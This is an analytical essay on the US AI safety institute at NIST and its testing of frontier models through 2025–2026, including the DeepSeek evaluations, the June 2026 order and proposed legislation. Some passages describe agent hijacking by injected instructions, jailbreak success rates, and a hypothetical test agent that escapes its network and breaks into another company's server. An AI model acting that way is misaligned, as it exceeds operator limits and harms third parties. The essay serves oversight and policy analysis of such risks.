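The institute carried out the plan's task on Chinese models within ten weeks of the plan's release. On September 30, 2025, it published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The tests included 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the institute had built privately with universities and other agencies. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the institute didn't need an agreement with the company to test them.

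NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- *Performance*: the best American model beat V3.1, the best from DeepSeek, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks, it solved over 20% more.
- *Cost*: one American model performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.
- *Hijacking*: agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
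- *Jailbreaks*: with one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- *Political content*: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives.
- *Use*: downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". When the institute tested Claude and o1 in 2024, it had told readers not to use its comparisons to choose between models.

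There is a good case for calling this advocacy. The White House had picked the country and one of the questions in advance. Somebody also had to decide which narratives counted as misleading, and no matching test of the American government's own claims appears in the announcement. NIST's heading that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" is based on a comparison with just one American model. The rise in downloads is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's description of a company "trailing far behind". Many users presumably cared about things the benchmarks didn't measure, such as being able to modify a model and run it themselves.

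But the tests look like real measurement. The institute named the models, gave them common tasks and used some private questions, which its published tests in 2024 had lacked. The jailbreak gap is also too large to explain easily by a slightly unfair choice of requests. It shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that the American ones were strong. The American and British institutes had got past Claude's safeguards in 2024, and NIST warned in its 2026 slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

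The institute's later reports also make pure advocacy less likely. It judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST reported that the model scored 74% on a public software engineering benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the institute's own private benchmark, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material too close to the public questions, or the private test may have been harder in ways that suited GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't easily check, because the test is kept secret to protect it, so they have to trust the institute. Its boss had made that harder by using its first big comparison as an advertisement.

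### What outlasted the change of party

Before Trump took office, NIST had supporters in both parties. Republican Senator Mike Rounds praised it for serving the whole government, and Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich saw relative consensus in the Senate that its role was important. In a passage quoted by Bloomberg Government, the policy researcher Dean Ball wrote that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a "progressive cultural cause" but predicted, fairly accurately, that a Republican administration would allow focused work on major AI risks.

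The work on standards, attacks and evaluation survived the change of government best. The standards work dated from Trump's own 2019 order and suited an administration that wanted American dominance. NIST updated its classification of attacks in March 2025, two months after the inauguration. The DeepSeek tests of hijacked agents dealt with what NIST calls indirect prompt injection in that classification. The Information Technology Laboratory, which leads the work on the AI RMF, also kept trust as its stated aim. The work on bias and social context was much more vulnerable, because the new administration objected to its vocabulary and probably to some of its purpose.

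Legal protection explains little of this. The White House targeted the framework's language on equity even though Congress had told NIST to support tests for bias. No law had created the institute, but it kept its agreements and received more work. Whether the administration had a use for the results mattered more in 2025, and it wanted tests of cyberattacks, biological weapons and Chinese models.

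The law may matter more in the long run. The duty to support tests for bias remains, and a later administration could act on it, while a new commerce secretary could change the institute's mission as easily as Lutnick did.

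## Frontier AI testing in 2026

In 2026, the federal government became much more interested in testing frontier models, but it gave most of the new work to agencies other than NIST. The AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with three more developers. It also lost two directors, was renamed again and was reportedly ordered to stop publishing some of its results.

### Standards for agents, and a director for four days

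In February, NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. It wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and agents to interoperate and act securely for their users. Security will probably be the hardest of these goals to standardize. Only a year earlier, NIST wrote that research on agent security was in its early stages, so a standards committee would have little settled practice to write down.

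The institute also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, the agency's AI platform. A developer whose model tests badly might lose a government customer.

In April, the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer reported, without naming a source for the claim, that Burns was removed partly because of hostility toward Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. There is a fair case for caution about a director who has just left a company the institute tests, but experience at a frontier developer can't have been disqualifying in itself, because Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as head of AI safety.

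### Agreements with three more developers

By then, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company had shared the model with 50 organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

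On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let the institute test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They build on older partnerships, which the institute had renegotiated to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives. xAI's agreement was a gain for the institute because the company had stayed out of its consortium in 2024.

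Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The agreements may well have survived, because two unnamed sources told Transformer that the institute was still testing frontier models. But outsiders could no longer easily check what the companies had agreed to.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

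The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions NIST once. Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave the agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
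2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

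The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, which could come well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer the government less time. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The table shows who received the main duties. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.

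| Duty | Lead | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmarks and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser, on behalf of Commerce |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | NSA director | None |
| Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Adviser, on behalf of Commerce |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities | Treasury | None |
| Directives on defending civilian federal systems | CISA | None |

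President Biden's 2023 order gave NIST about a dozen AI tasks. This order gives NIST none of its own and doesn't mention the institute. NIST also isn't on the list of agencies that the NSA's director should consult before deciding whether a model is covered.

Involving the NSA makes sense because it has experienced hackers and computers approved for classified work, while the institute's mission covers only unclassified evaluations. Once the White House decided to classify the benchmarks, it almost had to give another agency the lead.

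The new order defines a dangerous model more narrowly than Biden's order, which also covered models that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or escape human control. Under the new order, a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The institute remained responsible for those other dangers, at least formally.

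### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in mid-June the government allowed only US citizens to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The Commerce Department formally made the decision under export controls, which limit what Americans may supply to foreigners. The department that contains NIST therefore had the power to keep a model from customers, but an office other than NIST administers export controls.

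The institute's contribution is not public, although what happened to the models is. The best account of that contribution relies on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting. Transformer reported that Fall had received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's model and that the institute seemed to have tested it days before it went offline. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

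Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence. It described the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions, which Transformer repeated, includes Lutnick and the official in charge of export controls but nobody from NIST.

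Even less is known about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration delayed the model and then approved it, and Transformer says only that the institute was peripheral to the decision.

Transformer argues in its article for a stronger institute, so it had some reason to emphasize the current one's weakness. The test results may also have reached the decision-makers through Fall's briefings without anyone telling a reporter. But its account fits the June order, in which the White House gave NIST no decisions to make.

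### The halt to publications

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models. The Journal attributed the order to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

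Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 26. In a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, Budd (2026) asked them to let the institute continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it. He supported the NSA's new role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He only copied in the commerce secretary, although NIST is part of the Commerce Department.

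The halt was only partial. On July 17, the institute released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model that anyone can download. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other downloadable Chinese models, though NIST warned that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

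The institute plots overall capability on a scale where every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A gain of 400 points raises a 50% success rate on a task to 91%, and another 400 raises it to 99%. If the model starts at 1%, the first 400 points raise its success rate only to about 9%. The scale allows comparisons of models over several years, whereas a simple percentage score would soon reach its ceiling.

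The institute and its British counterpart tested a second Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27.

These reports make the official concern harder to understand. If the concern is that attackers could use a report to choose a model, it applies at least as much to a downloadable Chinese model as to an American one that its developer can monitor and switch off. Perhaps the administration found bad news about Chinese models more useful than bad news about American ones. But the institute's tests of unreleased American models also involve companies' secrets, unlike tests of downloadable models, and the directive isn't public.

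ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. This claim is too broad, because the institute had published guidance on AI incidents in October as well as the two Chinese assessments. The halt seems to have applied mainly to results for American frontier models, which the public is most likely to use.

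### A return to the older kind of test

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's head became acting director of the institute, which still had no permanent director in November.

On July 27, Kelley reported that another part of NIST had launched the AI Technology Evaluation. It returns to a method the agency knew well, grading models in selected areas on data that their developers haven't seen. The evaluation is probably the program that NIST describes as a "sequestered testbed" for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division.

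NIST had kept its test material secret in the face recognition tests and TrojAI too. As in the face recognition tests, a good score could help companies sell their products, which gives them a reason to take part.

But this kind of test needs an answer key, which is hard to write when the question is how much a model would help a terrorist. The new program therefore complements the institute's work and does not replace it.

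### The framework nobody could read

The White House's 60-day period for the voluntary framework ended on August 1. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said two days later that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but the White House wouldn't reveal its contents or when companies would start using it.

On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the administration would share the details only with participating companies. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still had not released the text.

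The June order allows this, because it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. But it calls only for the benchmarking process to be classified. The administration could have kept the test questions secret and still told the public who sees a model, how long they have and what happens if the result is alarming. Axios reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

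NIST wrote the AI RMF in public, but the result was vague. The 2026 framework may be much more precise, but outsiders can't tell. They also can't check Transformer's report that the institute would have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards.

### Super intelligence

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration hadn't explained how it would check whether they comply.

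The same month, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists six tasks that are nearly the same as those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

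Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but NIST's new documents also use it for ordinary models. The change is awkward for an agency that has spent years promoting consistent terminology, and a foreign reader could easily misunderstand what a standard applies to.

NIST's technical work continued under the new vocabulary. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next classification of attacks on machine learning and invited comments until December 18. The 2025 edition had only a short section on agents, while the new one focuses on attacks against them and has a separate index of those attacks.

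### When an agent exceeds its instructions

On October 16, the institute, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test highly capable agents. The document, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set.

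Suppose a developer tests an agent on a hacking exercise in a closed network. The agent finds a badly configured gateway, gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server to look for the answer. That is a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. If a monitor had blocked the agent at the gateway, it might have been a "near-miss". If the agent had broken in because an attacker hid instructions in a web page, the attack would be the primary cause, so the break-in wouldn't count as a control incident.

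The advice is for developers to give an agent only the access it needs, preferably on infrastructure they use once and discard, and to restrict it to a list of approved network addresses. They should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. After an incident, they should notify the government, and check and strengthen the containment before letting the agent continue.

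This was a change of subject, since Lutnick's examples of risk in 2025 hadn't included models that act against their operators' wishes. The White House's action plan had asked for work on AI incidents, though, and more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on them in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes the meeting and sets out the agency's plans to update its older guidelines on cyber incidents and clarify who is responsible for what.

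The October practices recommend that developers score the severity of incidents, but NIST and its partners left a common scoring method for future work, a gap much like the one in the AI RMF.

### DualChem

Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the institute, on October 28. The two had agreed in February 2025 to work together, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject, according to FedScoop.

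DualChem is a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could come from either an honest chemist or someone making a weapon. Older benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. If the 600 questions are a fair sample of the subject, the standard error of a 50% score is about two percentage points, so the gap between the best models and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

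The models often assessed the seriousness of a question's risks differently than the experts did. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Answering can be reasonable, since most people who ask how to synthesize a protein have good reasons. But Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern.

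Scale withheld the questions from developers, which fixes a weakness of the institute's 2024 tests. But the company has a commercial interest, because it sells testing services and told FedScoop it could build similar tests "over and over again" for the government. The results would be more convincing if the institute published its own run of the benchmark.

DualChem can't measure how much a model would help someone. A novice might get a correct answer and still fail in the laboratory, and an experienced chemist might succeed with a partly wrong one.

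### Reporting to the White House

In November, the institute's independence came into question. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the institute would move to the White House. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

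Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The people who decided what to do about Mythos and Fable seem to have given the institute little attention, so better access might make its tests more useful. But outsiders already have to take the institute's private tests on trust, and that will be harder if the White House can influence what it reports.

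### Measuring uplift

On November 24, the institute released Special Publication 2400-801, a draft guideline on how to evaluate the uplift people get from a model, a problem DualChem leaves open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments.

The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment with people. Suppose researchers give 100 novices a difficult but harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. They randomly choose 50 to work with a model, and the other 50 may use only a search engine. If 20 people in the first group succeed and 5 in the second, the success rates are 40% and 10%:

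uplift = 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points

Even with 100 volunteers, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. The novices might also do better with more practice using the model, and a harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one.

After testing o1 in 2024, the institute had already concluded that it would eventually need such experiments for biology. But a careful study can take months, and under the June order the government gets at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners.

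## Whether an agency without regulatory power was the right home

NIST's institute has tested frontier models since 2024 with no right to access them and no power to act on a bad result. Its supporters defend this arrangement on three grounds, and there is now enough evidence to check each one. On balance, NIST was a reasonable place to build the tests. The main weakness was that the tests were not connected to anyone with the power to act on the results, and moving the institute to another department would not fix that by itself.

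### Openness and punishment

A company has little reason to show a regulator a flaw that the regulator doesn't know about. Five leading developers have agreed to let the institute test their models, including by trying to jailbreak them. The developers' lawyers would probably have been more cautious if the institute could issue fines.

But the companies were also under pressure, first from a California AI bill and later from alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Drug companies show the Food and Drug Administration their trial results, including bad ones, because they can't sell a new drug otherwise. A regulator can therefore learn a lot if the law makes disclosure a condition of doing business.

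In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model days after its own institute seems to have tested it, which is worse for the argument. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on that decision, but other developers can't be sure of that. The legal protection for companies that share cybersecurity information with NIST also doesn't cover AI models.

A bill that the House science committee approved that month would close this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would exempt what a company gives the institute from freedom-of-information requests and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This would probably make companies more open. It would also keep regulators from using some of what companies disclosed, and lawyers could dispute whether the protection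 covers the results of the institute's own tests.

### Measurement before rules

NIST has argued since 2019 that research should come before standards. A rule against models that give "substantial" help with weapons is of little use if nobody can measure how much help a model gives. The institute did not publish its draft guideline on measuring this until November 2026.

However, that research has no obvious end. NIST still lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, and its October 2026 advice on AI incidents left a common severity score for later. Meanwhile, developers have released many generations of models. A legislature that waits for the science to mature might never write any rules.

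Many useful rules don't depend on precise measurement anyway. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of these ways:

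- giving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that isn't publicly available
- carrying out cyberattacks or acts such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Large developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and open their records to an outside auditor. A developer could do all of this without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is.

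Measurement does have to come before a rule that sets a pass mark. The draft, for example, treats the precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody can currently calculate either with much confidence.

### Surviving elections

The institute did outlast a change of party, and it kept some of its best people, including Paul Christiano.

The institute has become less independent since 2025, through changes that did not need a vote in Congress. The commerce secretary rewrote its mission, and the White House removed a director after four days and reportedly told the institute to stop publishing some results.

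Some people on the right also worry that political turnover could change the AI institute's mission. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Congress should protect that mission by establishing the AI institute in law. It accuses the Biden administration of imposing diversity policies on similar bodies and warns that a future administration could do so again. Democrats could make a similar complaint about how Trump's officials changed the AI institute's mission, so both parties have a reason to want a statute.

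A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but it wouldn't keep politics out of its work, as the White House's instruction to revise the AI RMF showed.

An independent commission, which might once have been the natural alternative, would now be exposed to politics, as NIST is. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a federal trade commissioner.

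### No right of access and no duty to act

As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute. No company has to show it a model either. Even its tasks under the 2025 AI Action Plan are only recommendations, according to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to expand the institute.

Voluntary access is least reliable for the models that most need testing. A developer has little to lose from a test of an ordinary model, but if the model is worrying and a rival is close behind, the developer has a reason to hand it over late or not at all. Access also doesn't necessarily go to the agencies that need it. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other critical US systems, still didn't have access to Mythos weeks after its release.

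When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had the power it needed but apparently no procedure for putting the institute's results in front of the people making the decision. Making the institute a regulator would be one solution, but guaranteeing its director a place in the discussion would be simpler. Under the science committee's bill, the White House would have to include the director whenever it brought agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

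This wouldn't solve the problem of access, since a director who hasn't seen a model has little to tell the council about it.

### Commerce and consensus

Some legislators doubt that the institute belongs in the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Their best evidence is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the institute's tests of DeepSeek to advertise American models.

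Yet the department's treatment of Anthropic shows that it doesn't simply promote the industry. Other departments have their own interests. The Defense Department buys AI, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

Critics can also object that seeking consensus makes NIST too slow for AI. NIST took eighteen months to write the AI RMF, and a leading model could now become average in that time.

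This criticism is fair of NIST's guidance but less fair of its testing, because the institute doesn't need a committee's approval to run a test. Its first DeepSeek evaluation came out within ten weeks of the AI Action Plan, while its guidance on misuse is apparently still a draft after more than two years. The science committee's bill could slow guidance further, because it would require the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standard or guideline.

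### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory power, so it is a useful test of whether a government tester needs it. The institute seems to have more influence than its American counterpart. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into British regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models.

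The British institute shows that a tester can get companies to acknowledge flaws, and ministers to pay attention, without the power to punish anyone. It also has far more money than its American counterpart. IFP estimates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of public spending to its institute as Britain does.

The evidence doesn't show that the British institute could stop a dangerous release. Finding a flaw that a company is glad to fix is much easier than persuading it to give up months of sales. Most leading developers are American, so Britain has less power over them, and they may find its testers less threatening as a result.

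Britain's example may also be hard to copy, because Leung's second job gives its institute a direct connection to the prime minister. The American institute had no such connection when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable, and a larger budget alone wouldn't have created one.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

NIST's guidance can have legal effects without the agency gaining new powers. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered companies a defense if they found and fixed a violation themselves and followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable framework. This gave companies a reason to follow voluntary guidance, but Colorado replaced the law in 2026.

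Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, has a similar provision. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST could change which practices qualify for this protection by publishing a new edition. The White House could also change them by directing NIST to delete parts of the profile.

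These defenses could protect a company that followed NIST's guidance but still accepted a serious risk, because NIST lets companies set their own risk tolerance. A court would find it easier to check whether the company had followed the process than whether its system was safe.

Congress could also override state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws on developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Texas law mostly restricts harmful uses of AI, so it might have survived.

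Federal contracts can also make NIST guidance binding. Defense contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's security requirements because the Defense Department writes them into contracts. Agencies could do the same with guidance on AI agents. Mahmood reports that some agencies are delaying or dropping AI agents because they have no clear security framework. Mahmood wants NIST to write one, with stricter protections for intelligence and defense than for routine office work.

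Setting safety terms in government contracts could work fairly quickly, since agencies want guidance on such terms. But a contract covers only what the government buys, and a developer could meet the terms while selling a riskier version to everyone else. The government also wants the best models for itself, which makes a threat to stop buying them less believable.

### Energy and the security agencies

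According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving the institute to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because its laboratories have weapons experts and secure computers. It would be a good place to test whether a model can help design a warhead, but less suited to testing whether a company's agent leaks customers' files. Its secrecy could also make the results even harder for outsiders to check.

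The June 2026 executive order already gives the security agencies part of the job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order makes the National Security Agency both standard-setter and verifier, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Mingyan Liu proposes adding two outside checks. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST, in consultation with the security agencies, would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Liu admits that an extra assessor would take time, which is a real drawback given the order's 30-day limit. But the proposal would keep the test questions secret while making the rules public.

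### What the bills would change

The science committee's bill and the Great American AI Act draft would take the institute in different directions.

| | Institute today | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | Statute that expires after 5 years | Statute that expires after 3 years |
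| Annual funding | $10 million from Congress in 2026 | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million, plus fees |
| Access to companies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory for licensed private auditors |
| Enforcement | None | None | Can discipline auditors and refer developers to the attorney general |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly make the present arrangement more secure. It would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it run both classified and unclassified tests. The director could publish evaluations at their discretion. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, well above the $195,200 limit on the ordinary federal pay scale.

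The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, its sponsor, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more money and promised to work on the figure later. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule had effectively capped the sum at $20 million.

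Under the bill, the commerce secretary also "may" study moving the institute out of NIST, but doesn't have to. The study would compare only transferring the institute to another Commerce Department agency and making it a separate agency within the department. It could recommend new powers and more money, but it would not consider a move to the Energy Department.

The Great American AI Act draft would go much further, taking the institute out of NIST and having it license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. A large frontier developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor would report to the institute twice a year. The developer wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but breaking the draft's transparency rules could cost it up to $1 million a day.

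Private auditors could grow faster than a government office and pay better salaries. Fathom, a group that campaigns for the idea, argues that competing auditors would keep improving their methods and that the government could revoke the license of any whose work failed in practice. But when the risk is catastrophic, the government might not discover that an auditor is bad until the catastrophe happens. Developers would also choose and pay their own auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient.

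The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal addresses this conflict by having a federal body accredit the auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. But the fees would be optional, so the companies that most needed an audit might not join. Accreditation would suit NIST well, since it already accredits private testing laboratories in other fields. It's therefore a little odd that the draft Great American AI Act would remove the institute from NIST just as it took on a similar task.

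The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress, partly because most Democrats found its preemption of state laws too broad. Its sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

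The FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed auditors and adds the regulatory power the institute has always lacked. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk reports that violating such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million. The institute's findings would then matter much more, because the head of its own department could act on them. But companies might also volunteer less information, and mandatory audits would have to make up for the loss.

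None of this is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.
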